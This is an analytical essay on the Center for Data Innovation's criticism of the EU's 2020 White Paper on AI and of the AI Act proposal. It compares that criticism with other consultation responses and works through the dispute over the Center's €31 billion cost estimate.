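# The Center for Data Innovation's response to the EU's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, and its later campaign on the AI Act

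## The Commission's proposal and the think tank that answered it (2019 to early 2020)

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, issued a policy document called the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence. In it the Commission proposed to invest more in AI and regulate its riskier uses, and invited public comment. The Center for Data Innovation (the Center), a think tank with offices in Washington and Brussels, replied that June. Eline Chivot, the analyst who wrote the reply, thought the proposed rules would slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The EU adopted the AI Act, a law regulating AI, in 2024.

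White papers come early in EU lawmaking and are not binding. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, they contain proposals for EU action in a particular area and are meant to open a debate with the public, interested groups, the European Parliament and the Council (where the member states' governments sit) in order to reach a political consensus. Chivot was therefore responding to a set of options, many of them phrased as things the EU "could" do, rather than to draft legislation.

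### Money and rules

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two parts, an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". The first covered investment and skills. Europe had invested some €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and the Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. It proposed testing centres, a "lighthouse" research centre to draw talent from abroad, university networks offering master's programmes in AI, and a €100 million pilot fund to buy stakes in innovative AI projects. Every member state would have at least one hub with real expertise in AI to advise smaller firms. The Commission also wanted hospitals, transport operators and other public services to start using AI quickly.

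The trust half of the White Paper deals with regulation. The Commission wrote that lack of trust, along with a shortage of money and skills, was a main factor holding back wider use of AI. It argued that clear rules would increase adoption by giving citizens confidence and companies legal certainty. It also worried that the single market would suffer because companies might face different rules in each country. Malta had introduced a voluntary certification scheme, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and a German expert commission had called for a five-level system running from no regulation to outright bans.

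The Commission accepted that many existing laws already covered AI, including rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety, but it listed gaps. General EU safety law applied to products and not to services, and outside a few sectors it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. The law mainly covered risks present when a product goes on sale, but a system that learns or receives frequent updates can change afterwards. It was also unclear who was responsible if someone other than the manufacturer added the AI later. And because many AI systems are opaque, a person harmed by one may struggle to prove that anyone broke a rule. The Commission concluded that new AI-specific legislation "may be needed".

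### Which AI counted as high-risk

The new mandatory requirements would in principle apply only to high-risk AI. An application would count as high-risk only if it met two conditions. First, it had to be used in a sector on a closed list of those where significant risks were to be expected. The Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks, for instance by affecting someone's legal rights, threatening injury, death or serious damage, or having effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

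A hospital program that reads scans and flags possible tumours is high-risk because healthcare is a listed sector and a mistake can kill a patient. The hospital's appointment scheduler, an example the Commission itself gave, is not high-risk, because a flaw in it will not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. Software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would be high-risk regardless of sector, because the Commission made exceptions for recruitment and for uses affecting workers' rights. It made another for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and other intrusive surveillance.

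The test is harder to apply if the scheduler also decides which patients see a specialist first. Delay can hurt people, so whether the scheduler counts as high-risk depends on how large a risk must be before it is "significant", a word the Commission did not define. Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020), in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German think tank cep, criticised this vagueness and thought it unclear who would decide whether an application was high-risk. They still judged the risk-based approach proportionate and the Commission's plan appropriate on the whole.

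### What a high-risk system would have to do

In rough terms, the requirements would have obliged the scan reader's developer to use training data broad enough to cover the relevant situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination. The Commission had in mind cases like a system that learns mostly from men's data and performs worse for women. The developer would keep records of the data set and how it was selected, document the programming and training methods and, in certain cases, keep the data itself. Authorities could ask to see all this, subject to protection for trade secrets. The hospital would be told the tool's purpose, limits and expected accuracy. The tool would have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate its data.

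Human oversight was the most flexible item. The Commission described several forms of it. A person could approve each output before it took effect, review decisions afterwards, monitor the system live with a stop button, or build limits into the design. Refusing social security benefits might need prior approval, while a later review might be enough for refusing a credit card.

The White Paper treated remote biometric identification separately. The term covers identifying people at a distance in a public space by continuously checking their faces or other biological traits against a database. It does not cover a border gate that compares one traveller with one passport. EU data protection law already prohibited this kind of processing, with narrow exceptions, and the Commission promised a "broad European debate" on which circumstances, if any, might justify it.

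To check that products like the scan reader met the legal requirements before going on the market, the Commission proposed a prior conformity assessment. The EU has long used such checks for many kinds of product. For AI, they could include testing, inspection and certification, and could extend to the algorithms and the training data. Lawyers at Covington pointed out on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that companies might have to disclose both.

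AI would go through a sector's existing assessment procedure where there was one. Medical software already fell under the EU's medical device rules, so the scan reader would not have faced a wholly new procedure. Elsewhere the EU might have to create procedures, and member states could entrust assessments to notified bodies, the outside organisations they designate for this work. A system that kept learning might need repeated checks. If a check revealed a problem with the training data, the developer would have to fix it, for instance by retraining the system in the EU. The requirement would apply to foreign and European companies alike, and national authorities would still police products after sale.

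None of this would apply to the appointment scheduler, though ordinary law still would. Its maker could apply for a voluntary quality label by agreeing to meet the high-risk requirements or a similar set, which would then become binding. Gasparotti and colleagues welcomed the label but noted that it might not stay voluntary in practice, because companies would feel pushed to join if consumers came to value it.

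### The Center and its backers

The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank founded in 2006. *About the Center* gives the Center's mission as promoting "pragmatic public policies designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". ITIF states its leanings more openly, calling innovation "almost always a force for good" and holding that public policy should almost always err on the side of encouraging it.

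Both organisations describe their supporters as corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, as it stood in July 2026, listed Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those giving more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also listed companies whose main business is not technology, such as Pfizer, Boeing and Walmart. The list does not give individual amounts or show who contributed in 2020.

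Some evidence for that year comes from a critic, the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. Its *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), written with the group LobbyControl, reported that Google's entry in the EU's lobbying register listed membership of the Center, while the Center's own entry didn't mention Google. The two groups said the Center disclosed neither its members nor its funders, which they considered a clear violation of the register's code of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory filed complaints against both the Center and ITIF. In response to a separate inquiry, recounted in SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, ITIF called attempts to equate its funding with a lack of independence "reductive". Google sells AI and stood to bear some of the cost of the proposed checks, so a Commission official reading the Center's submissions had good reason to want to know about the connection, even though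 a donor list can't refute an argument.

Chivot was the Center's senior policy analyst in Brussels. ITIF's *Eline Chivot* says she worked on European technology policy there. The European Leadership Network's *Eline Chivot* says she previously worked for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, and for the trade association DigitalEurope, where she managed relations with the technology industry.

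### Precaution and innovation

The Center's argument relies on a contrast between two principles, both loosely defined. One of them, the precautionary principle, is an established part of EU policy. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary of Commission guidance from 2000, it allows a rapid response to a possible danger to health or the environment. Authorities may, for example, stop the distribution of a product likely to be hazardous before the science permits a full evaluation of the risk. The treaty article reproduced in LSU Law's *The Precautionary Principle* makes the principle a foundation of the EU's environmental policy.

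ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave a much stricter definition. Under it, anyone proposing a technology that may carry a risk must prove that it will do no harm, and governments should limit its use until they do. ITIF thought this sensible for nuclear power but damaging for most other things, including AI. It particularly disliked what it called "Mother may I?" rules, which require a company to get special government permission before using a technology.

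The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle and sorts them by strength. Under the weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments only have to avoid using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This form does not specify who bears the burden of proof. ITIF was attacking something close to the strongest form. The White Paper falls between the two. Makers of high-risk AI would have had to show compliance before selling it, while makers of other AI would have had nothing new to prove.

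The innovation principle is newer. Kaivanto traces it to a group of companies, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, which since 2013 has urged EU institutions to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a new policy or rule. The Commission adopted the idea and committed in its 2018 AI strategy to applying it to any new rules on AI, so both the Commission and its critics claimed to be following the principle.

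ITIF's version goes further. ITIF argued that most innovations are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should remove obstacles to them and regulate case by case, where markets and existing law will not suffice and the potential harm is more than minor. Kaivanto classes this as a "super-strong" form, a mirror image of the most extreme precaution. That seems a little unfair, since the text explicitly allows for regulation. But ITIF does favor innovation in its treatment of uncertainty. Its rule that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits" is a poor one for a harm that is both uncertain and very large.

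Kaivanto proposes comparing the expected losses from two kinds of mistake, wrongly blocking a good technology and wrongly allowing a bad one. The regulator should step in if the expected loss from wrongly blocking the technology is small enough relative to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it, let the technology through if it is large enough, and wait and monitor if it falls in between. The weak forms of both principles are compatible within this scheme. Disputes about AI rules then become disputes about the size of the two losses, which evidence can inform.

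### What the Center had already argued

The Center for Data Innovation had set out its position about a year before the White Paper, when an expert group appointed by the Commission asked for comments on draft ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". In its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the Center approved of the guidelines being voluntary and of their attention to skills and vulnerable groups. It then made five main criticisms. The draft was too negative about AI. It overlooked that Europe would have little influence over AI ethics worldwide unless it led in developing and using the technology. It treated user trust as a competitive advantage. It presented AI as an ethical trade-off, even though AI could also correct human bias. And it called for transparency and explainability, which the Center thought would limit AI's development.

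The Center disputed what became the Commission's main economic argument for regulating, calling the idea that trust would make Europe competitive "wishful thinking". It wrote that studies had found similar levels of consumer trust in digital technologies in the EU and the United States, even though American privacy rules were looser, and that the quality, cost and range of applications would drive adoption. This is a reasonable challenge, and the Commission gave no figures in the White Paper to answer it. But the comparison covers digital technologies in general, and patients may feel differently about a machine that reads biopsies.

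The Center argued that the guidelines' demand for explainability held algorithms to a higher standard than people, since nobody demands that a human decision-maker explain each step. It also argued that the demand could reduce accuracy, because some of the most accurate systems are hard to explain. It feared too that "transparency" might force companies to reveal their source code to competitors. It proposed "algorithmic accountability" instead, under which a system's operator uses a variety of controls to verify that the system works as intended and to find and correct harmful outcomes. The White Paper partly addressed the concern about source code, since the records it called for were for authorities to inspect and trade secrets would be protected.

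Chivot responded to the White Paper on the day it appeared, writing in *EU Should Be Building Connections, Not Walls* that the EU had "chosen the right goal but the wrong tactics". She also criticised the Commission's data strategy, published the same day, as protectionist. She welcomed plans to widen access to high-value data sets, invest in digital skills and improve data security. The skills programme was in the White Paper's excellence half, while the data measures were mostly in the data strategy, though the White Paper also endorsed better access to data.

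She wanted to scale back the regulatory half. She argued that new legislation would add to the costs of businesses using AI, and that the calls for extra compliance mechanisms, governance structures and labels came from "unjustified fears", which industry-led standards and best practices would address better. The White Paper also left room for standards to spell out the detail of its requirements, so the disagreement was over whether a legal obligation should back those standards.

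She also argued that an extensive body of product safety and liability law already applied to AI, as the Commission itself acknowledged. That is true, but she did not mention the gaps that the Commission went on to list. The omission matters little for the scan reader, which medical device law already covered. It matters much more for a service that runs on AI or a product whose behaviour changes after sale, and she gave no reason to think that existing law was enough for these.

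## The June 2020 response and the other answers to the consultation

The Center for Data Innovation dated its response to the White Paper 14 June 2020, the last day for public comment. Chivot, in *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper*, summarized the filing in one paragraph. The Center's main complaint was that the Commission was sending a "contradictory message" by promising to promote AI while proposing measures that would slow it down. A week later Ambur (2020), in a post to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, quoted two passages from the full text, one on when to regulate and the other on foreign alliances.

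### The objections to the White Paper

The Commission had said that it would avoid overly prescriptive rules, use AI to make Europe more competitive and enable scientific breakthroughs. Chivot thought its proposals would work against all three aims. But the Commission had declared a "twin objective" of promoting AI and addressing the risks of certain uses, and it is not contradictory to have two aims that sometimes conflict. Chivot's criticism holds only if the rules would deter more use of AI than they encouraged. The Commission expected the opposite, because it thought clear rules would build trust. Chivot's summary has no figures on this, and the Center didn't publish a cost estimate until 2021.

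Chivot also wrote that the Commission "unwisely embraces the precautionary principle". By ITIF's strict definition of the principle, that fairly describes the rules for the scan reader, but it doesn't fit the appointment scheduler, which most AI more closely resembles.

Next, Chivot called the requirements for AI systems unrealistic. The summary does not identify which ones, but even people who wanted to keep the requirements gave the complaint some support. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, a submission from researchers at Cambridge, Copenhagen and Valencia, found the requirements proportionate and technically practical but asked for clear benchmarks for phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "all relevant scenarios". They were particularly concerned about the demand for reproducible results because,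 they noted, most AI systems are not deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The Commission would have to decide whether each individual result had to repeat or only the general pattern. A developer could not have built a product to the text as it stood, though better drafting might have fixed that.

The Center's objection that the Commission did not emphasise data quality is harder to understand. The White Paper contained a requirement on training data, which Belfield and colleagues discussed under the heading of data quality. Perhaps the Center wanted more emphasis or a different kind. The EU's data protection supervisor made a more limited criticism, that the Commission had named biased data sets and flawed design as sources of risk to individuals and should have added poor data quality.

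Chivot also complained that the Commission focused too narrowly on trustworthy and ethical AI, continuing the Center's 2019 argument that trust would not make Europe competitive. The complaint seems wrong about the White Paper as a whole, since half of it was about investment, research and skills, but there was real disagreement over whether the regulatory half's emphasis on trust would help Europe compete. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* argued that trustworthy technology would help European AI compete in the long term, because accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that the industry needs. It cited evidence that most Europeans wanted AI to be carefully managed, which shows public support for regulation but doesn't show that regulation would make people more inclined to use AI.

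Chivot called the proposed conformity assessments "onerous and counterproductive". Much of the consultation was about these checks, and ITIF submitted a separate filing on them.

### What the Center wanted instead

Chivot asked the Commission to replace its plan with a proportionate approach based on the innovation principle. Chivot also wanted it to ensure legal certainty, limit the cost of using AI, give priority to dialogue with industry and involve the EU's partners and democratic allies. The Commission could have agreed to most of this, since it had already endorsed the innovation principle and also wanted legal certainty.

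In the first passage that Ambur quoted, the Center urged the Commission to encourage development and testing under voluntary industry best practices, and to consider new regulation only in high-risk scenarios "where there is clear evidence of consumer harm". The Center was therefore open to some new rules, and it agreed with the Commission that they should apply to high-risk uses. But it wanted clear evidence of harm before regulating, whereas the Commission was willing to act on a likely risk.

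How demanding this is depends on what counts as evidence, which the quoted passage leaves open. If several scan readers already on sale had missed tumours, a regulator could take that as evidence about scan readers in general and require checks on the next one. But if the evidence had to concern the particular product, the rules would always arrive after patients had been hurt.

The Center's condition also refers to consumers, but many of the people affected by high-risk AI aren't consumers in any ordinary sense. A nurse whose job application is rejected by a program hasn't bought anything, and neither has a passer-by whose face the police scan. Harm from an opaque system is also hard to prove, so it could be common even if clear evidence of it were scarce. The condition works best for harms that are visible, reversible and quick to appear, and works badly for discrimination, which a rejected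 applicant may never discover.

In the second passage, the Center advised the EU to ally with other democracies if it wanted its values to prevail over China's. "Go-it-alone strategies and knee-jerk regulatory proposals will isolate the EU," it warned. The Commission had promised to cooperate with like-minded countries, so the two disagreed mainly about whether to seek agreement with those countries before legislating.

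### ITIF's case against the checks

ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission's White Paper* (2020), written by Nigel Cory and dated 12 June, is a separate filing from Chivot's. Like Chivot, Cory disliked the precautionary approach, but he concentrated on trade. He argued that a pre-market check specific to Europe would act as a non-tariff barrier, a rule that obstructs imports without taxing them. He expected it to keep some foreign firms out of the European market and reduce the sales of those that entered. He thought small firms would suffer most because they have less time and money to spend on satisfying different tests in different places.

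Cory doubted that the EU could adapt its system for testing physical goods, such as toys, to AI. He thought this raised serious practical and technical questions, and that policymakers needed much more research before settling on a framework. The White Paper gives some reason to agree, since an AI system may keep learning after it is tested, while a toy generally stays the same.

Cory's best evidence was the EU's experience with its new rules for medical devices and for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. He said the EU had too few standards and too little testing capacity to carry them out. This is more persuasive than a general warning about red tape because it concerns existing European rules of the kind the Commission wanted to extend. It also applies directly to the scan reader, which is a medical device. A backlog at the testing body would delay good products as long as bad ones.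 But the shortage is a reason to build capacity before the checks become compulsory, and it doesn't show that they would be useless once the capacity existed.

Cory also objected to where the testing would take place. When a product needed an outside test, EU law allowed only notified bodies located in a member state to do it, so an American developer could not rely on a report from an American laboratory. Cory called this the kind of localisation barrier that the Commission opposed at the World Trade Organization. He was also alarmed by a remark from Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, that the EU could make manufacturers retrain their algorithms in Europe on European data. He warned that other countries might copy the approach and use it against European firms. The EU could have answered much of this criticism by recognising foreign laboratories while keeping the checks.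 Cory noted that the EU and the United States had already had to deal with limited access to certification in other sectors.

The filing also raised the concern that source code disclosure could become mandatory. The Commission had promised to protect trade secrets, but the concern had some basis. Belfield and colleagues, who supported the checks, expected that testing a system against benchmarks would often be enough, but that authorities would sometimes need the underlying code or the data itself. They therefore wanted the testing centres to meet strict cybersecurity and confidentiality standards.

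Cory's broader case against precaution is weaker. He wrote that advocates of regulation overstate the risks of biased algorithms because they wrongly assume that market forces would not stop flawed systems from spreading. Market forces do work against a product that fails its buyer. But a hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants may still satisfy the employer who bought it, since the employer fills the job and the applicants do not pay for the software.

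Still, Cory accepted that there "may well be a role" for a government-designed or government-approved testing process for certain applications. He mainly advised the Commission to work out an approach with like-minded countries first. If it went ahead anyway, he said, it should plan from the start for its system to work with those of other countries.

### Who should do the checking

DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the technology trade association where Chivot had once worked, shared the Center's doubts about pre-market checks, saying they "could be challenging in practice" and were often not the best solution. It warned that smaller companies might be unable to afford expensive and repeated assessments. It saw "little to no gaps" in the existing law on safety and liability, and it rejected the idea that new AI regulation would build trust among small businesses, which already found European rules a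 burden.

Yet the association was friendlier to the White Paper than the Center was. It welcomed the document and largely agreed with the risk-based approach, but sought to narrow the high-risk category. It wanted regulators to consider how likely a harm was as well as how severe, and to weigh the benefits lost by not using AI. It also wanted the obligations to match the problem. For example, if a system was trained on unrepresentative data and performed worse for some ethnic groups, the law might set accuracy thresholds across those groups. Such thresholds would not help with a system that predicted collisions on a production line, which would need a safety measure instead.

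DIGITALEUROPE proposed that companies assess their own products, and only where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety. Authorities could ask for documents if they suspected a breach. It suggested good internal governance as an alternative to assessing individual products, perhaps with a voluntary certificate for a company's development process. The company could then release new versions without reassessing each one, which would ease the problem of systems that change after sale. But a sound process can still produce a system that misreads scans, and an assessor who looks only at the process may not notice.

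Belfield and colleagues took the opposite view. Their main recommendation was to keep mandatory assessment by independent testing centres and "not water it down". They argued that engineers must meet strict requirements before building a bridge, so it makes no sense to demand less of the self-driving car that crosses it. They distrusted self-assessment because small companies would have to build their own assessment systems, developers are often not experts in the risks their products create, and companies had abused or botched self-assessment before, citing Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon. Volkswagen is an awkward example because its diesel cars cheated on official emissions tests, which suggests that a determined company can sometimes fool an outside examiner too.

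Both sides claimed to be protecting small firms. DIGITALEUROPE thought small firms could not afford outside assessment. Belfield and colleagues thought these firms could not afford to carry out assessments themselves and would benefit from testing centres that also gave advice. Which would be better for small firms depends on what the centres would charge and how much preparation the firms would still have to do, and neither submission gave an estimate.

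They also disagreed about which harms should count. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to remove "immaterial damage" from the definition of risk, arguing that the concept was vague and would create legal uncertainty. Belfield and colleagues wanted to keep it because it covered harms such as lost privacy, discrimination and damage to reputation. Removing it would have made the law more predictable for companies, which was one of Chivot's demands, but would also have left out much of what worried people about AI in hiring and policing.

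In other respects, the researchers wanted to go further than the Commission. They wanted suppliers of general-purpose components to follow the requirements too, since a fault might lie in the component and not in the product built from it. They also wanted developers to record incidents and how much computing power they used, and they opposed any exemption for systems already in use. They doubted that human oversight would work by itself, because people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, and the person supervising it may end up taking the blame for its mistakes.

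GovAI's position was more cautious. Its researchers supported the trust measures as a way to reduce risks to safety and rights, but wanted the framework to be proportionate and flexible so that it would not stifle innovation. Their concern about the burden of regulation resembled Chivot's, but they still supported the Commission's general direction.

### Too much precaution or too little

Other respondents complained that the Commission had not been precautionary enough. BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, wanted to keep technologies that pose significant harms off the market until they had been tested and certified. It opposed self-assessment in principle, at least for high-risk uses, and wanted the power to ban some systems as a last resort. This position comes close to the precautionary principle as ITIF described it. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar whose feedback the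 Commission had invited, questioned the assumption that AI was beneficial. According to LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, she argued that developers must be able to verify the benefits and that Europe should promote only AI that reliably does what its makers claim.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU's institutions on data protection, examined the precautionary principle in more detail. In an opinion dated 29 June, the EDPS (2020) called for its "strict application" to AI because the technology was at an early stage and people knew little about its effects on society. It explained that the EU's version of the principle requires precautions when nobody can assess an unknown risk or adequately foresee the probability of a grave one. Precautions can be bans, but they can also be labels, monitoring, licences or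 rules on liability.

The EDPS thought the White Paper failed this test because its approach was "all or nothing". EU data protection law imposes some duties on everyone who processes personal data and adds more as the risk rises. The Commission's plan had no such lower tier. The EDPS wanted basic safeguards for all AI, including documentation, transparency about a system's purpose and some means of redress. These safeguards would have covered the appointment scheduler. The EDPS also wanted to forbid some uses from the outset and supported a moratorium on automated recognition of people in public spaces.

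Chivot and the EDPS reached opposite conclusions about the same proposal, mostly because they had different ideas of precaution. Chivot looked at the requirement that high-risk products pass a check before being sold, while the EDPS looked at everything the Commission had left alone. Given the EDPS's objection, the claim that the Commission had embraced the precautionary principle seems exaggerated, at least for AI as a whole.

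But the same opinion supports the Center's case for relying on existing law. The EDPS found the links between the risks the Commission described and specific gaps in the law "unclear". It said extra regulation appeared unnecessary for risks to people whose personal data an AI system processes, because data protection law already required organisations to assess and manage those risks. It also asked why an update that changed an AI product posed a different legal problem from an update to any other software. These arguments are better than the ones Chivot had made in February, and a dislike of regulation can't explain them, because the EDPS wanted more protection.

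The EDPS was also sceptical of the Commission's enthusiasm for AI. The Commission had called the technology mature enough for large-scale use in healthcare and transport without citing any scientific evidence. The EDPS cited a count of studies published since 2013, which found 531 on AI and data analysis for medical images and only 10 on managing disease. AI could therefore be mature enough for reading scans but not for other work in a hospital. Chivot and Cory both worried that regulation would slow adoption, which would be a loss only where the technology works.

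### The Commission's count and the September feedback

The European Commission published the consultation results on 17 July. Science|Business reported that, of 1,215 responses, 42% favoured a new regulatory framework for AI, 33% thought changes to existing legislation could be enough, and only 3% considered current legislation sufficient.

The Center doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because it preferred voluntary practices but would accept new rules if there was evidence of harm. The percentages don't measure European opinion, since respondents chose to take part and a trade association with hundreds of members could count the same as one citizen. They do show that the Commission had little reason to think its critics wanted it to leave the law unchanged.

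Respondents agreed much more about the investment half of the White Paper. According to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a summary from an electronics industry association, 90% of respondents rated work on skills as important or very important, and 88% gave those ratings to support for research and innovation. The Center shared the view of the large majority at least on skills.

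The Commission then set out four policy options in an inception impact assessment, an early outline of possible legislation that is open to comment before drafting. The Center for Data Innovation (2020) announced its feedback on 10 September. Chivot's *Response to the European Commission's Roadmap on Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* describes the feedback as a summary of each option with comments. The announcement does not include the Center's preferred option. The Commission went on to assess choices including a voluntary labelling scheme, separate measures for individual sectors, and mandatory requirements for high-risk AI across the economy. Judging by its June filing, the Center would have found the mandatory requirements the hardest to accept without evidence that consumers were already being harmed.

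## The 2021 cost estimate and the dispute over it

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that summer the Center estimated the costs it had complained about. Benjamin Mueller, a senior policy analyst at the Center who had previously worked in financial technology, produced the estimate. He already disliked the proposal and described it to Fortune (2021) as "a damaging blow" to the Commission's goal of making the EU a global leader in AI.

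The Commission had kept most of the White Paper's regulatory half. *The AI Act*, a 2022 analysis by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues for the consultancy Intellera, compares the two lists of requirements. All five of the White Paper's requirements for high-risk AI reappear in the proposal, along with the conformity assessment. The Commission added a risk management system and a quality management system, meaning documented procedures a company uses to ensure that its products meet the requirements. It also proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities.

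The definition of high-risk AI changed more. The Commission dropped the test that combined a risky sector with a risky use. Instead, it listed as high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices and toys, and particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under this scheme, the scan reader and the program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs were high-risk, but the hospital's appointment scheduler was not.

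Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, published in July 2021, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025, and that a small business with one high-risk product could have to pay up to €400,000. The main numbers came from a support study that the Commission had ordered from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, not from the Commission's own impact assessment, which Mueller said he had used.

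### From 17% to €31 billion

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated what the White Paper's five requirements would cost for a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks the requirements would create, estimated how long each would take and priced the labour at €32 an hour. This gave about 343 hours of work, or €10,977. It then added €18,300 for extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time, for a total of €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the system's development cost. The requirement for robustness and accuracy cost the most, at €10,733, and the one for training data cost the least, at €2,763.

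Extending the estimate from one AI system to the whole economy required a forecast of AI spending. In the higher of two forecasts, EU investment in AI would rise from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, for a total of €182 billion over the five years. Taking 17.22% of that total gives €31.3 billion.

So Mueller did not invent the number. Renda and colleagues printed the yearly amounts that add up to it, in a table for "100% coverage". But for them it was an intermediate step. They went on to assume that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and they applied a business-as-usual factor, a deduction for things companies would do even without the law. The choice of assumptions makes an enormous difference:

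| What the estimate covers | 2021–2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, no deduction | €31.3 billion | €11.4 billion |
| 35% of AI, no deduction | €11.0 billion | €4.0 billion |
| 10% of AI, no deduction | €3.1 billion | €1.1 billion |
| 10% of AI, with the business-as-usual deduction | €2.4 billion | €0.7 billion |
| The same, plus conformity assessments | €4.4 billion | €1.5 billion |

The 35% is Mueller's own estimate of how much of the economy the high-risk rules would affect. Scaling the cost by 35%, or by 10%, assumes that high-risk systems cost the same as others and that their share stays constant. Scaling by 35% gives €11 billion over five years, which is close to the Center's figure for 2025 alone only by coincidence.

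The predicted fall of almost 20% in AI investment also depends on an assumption about how companies react to higher costs. If a company has a fixed budget and every AI project costs 17% more, it can buy about 15% less AI. A fall of almost 20% would require companies to cut back further, which is possible, but they would do so only on the AI that bears the extra cost. If high-risk AI makes up a tenth of AI investment, and that tenth shrinks by a fifth, total investment falls by 2%.

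### How much of AI is high-risk

A Commission official told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that the Center had multiplied the percentage cost by all AI investment when it should have used only investment in high-risk AI. CEPS, which had led the support study, made the same objection that September. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration. CEPS had a stake in defending its own work, but it was clearly right on this point. The costly requirements applied to high-risk AI, so applying them to every system overstates the cost of the proposal.

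Mueller replied that the 10% figure was arbitrary. He had added up the value of the sectors on the high-risk list and found that as much as 35% of the European economy was exposed. He also expected the share to rise, because many definitions in the proposal were vague and regulators could extend the list.

The 10% was an assumption. Renda and colleagues wrote that the actual proportion "is unknown" and would depend on the definition of high-risk AI. CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the assumption. According to CEPS, the Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the five-year cost at about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion before any deduction.

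Mueller's 35% is a worse guess because it counts whole sectors, whereas the Commission had listed particular uses. In education, CEPS's example, only systems that assess students or determine access to education would be high-risk. A program that plans a school's timetable would not count, but Mueller's method includes it, along with the hospital's appointment scheduler. The method also works only if AI spending is spread across sectors in the same way as economic output. Even if Mueller was right about all this, his share gives €11 billion, so the headline figure was still nearly three times too high.

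Companies have to plan years ahead, so it is fair to warn them that the list of high-risk uses may grow. But that possibility doesn't justify treating all AI as high-risk from the start.

### What firms would have done anyway

The Commission's official also said that companies already have to make their products robust and accurate to sell them, so the Center should not have counted all that work as a cost of the law. Mueller answered that if this were true, it would surely undermine the need for the law. The official replied that people's safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill.

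Mueller's retort doesn't work. If nine in ten companies already test their products properly, a law can cost the industry little on average and still matter a great deal to customers of the companies that don't.

He would have done better to question the size of the deduction. Renda and colleagues assumed that no sector could avoid more than half of the compliance cost. They applied the full 50% saving to the IT industry and scaled the saving for other sectors by how intensively they used data, which produced a saving of only about 9% across the economy. They then assumed that the other sectors would move towards the IT industry's level as they got used to the rules, which raised the saving to 36% by 2025. Much of that saving comes from companies learning to comply with the law, which they would not do without it. Still, the deduction only reduces the five-year cost from €3.1 billion to €2.4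 billion, so the argument over it matters much less than the one over the high-risk share.

### Costs that neither side's number included

The support study may have underestimated the cost of each high-risk system. Most of the experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The researchers left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, and they did not estimate the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. They also reported that qualified notified bodies were "in extremely short supply", as ITIF's Nigel Cory had warned in 2020.

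The 17% doesn't include conformity assessments either, although the Center had singled these out as onerous in its response to the White Paper. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside assessment of one product would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of its development cost. Adding these assessments brings their five-year total to €4.4 billion. This is about a seventh of the figure the Center announced, but well above the one CEPS gave in its reply, which covered only compliance costs.

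Other corrections lower the Center's estimate. Its total includes costs for 2021 and 2022, but Tech Monitor thought it unlikely that the law would be in place before 2023. Starting the count in 2023 removes €6.5 billion. Mueller also used the higher of two forecasts of AI spending by Renda and colleagues. There was some reason to do so, because they considered it the more likely of the two, but the lower forecast gives €13.6 billion even if the law covers all AI. In September 2021 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021) projected EU investment in AI of €22.4 billion in 2025, a third of the amount used in the Center's estimate, though it defined AI investment differently.

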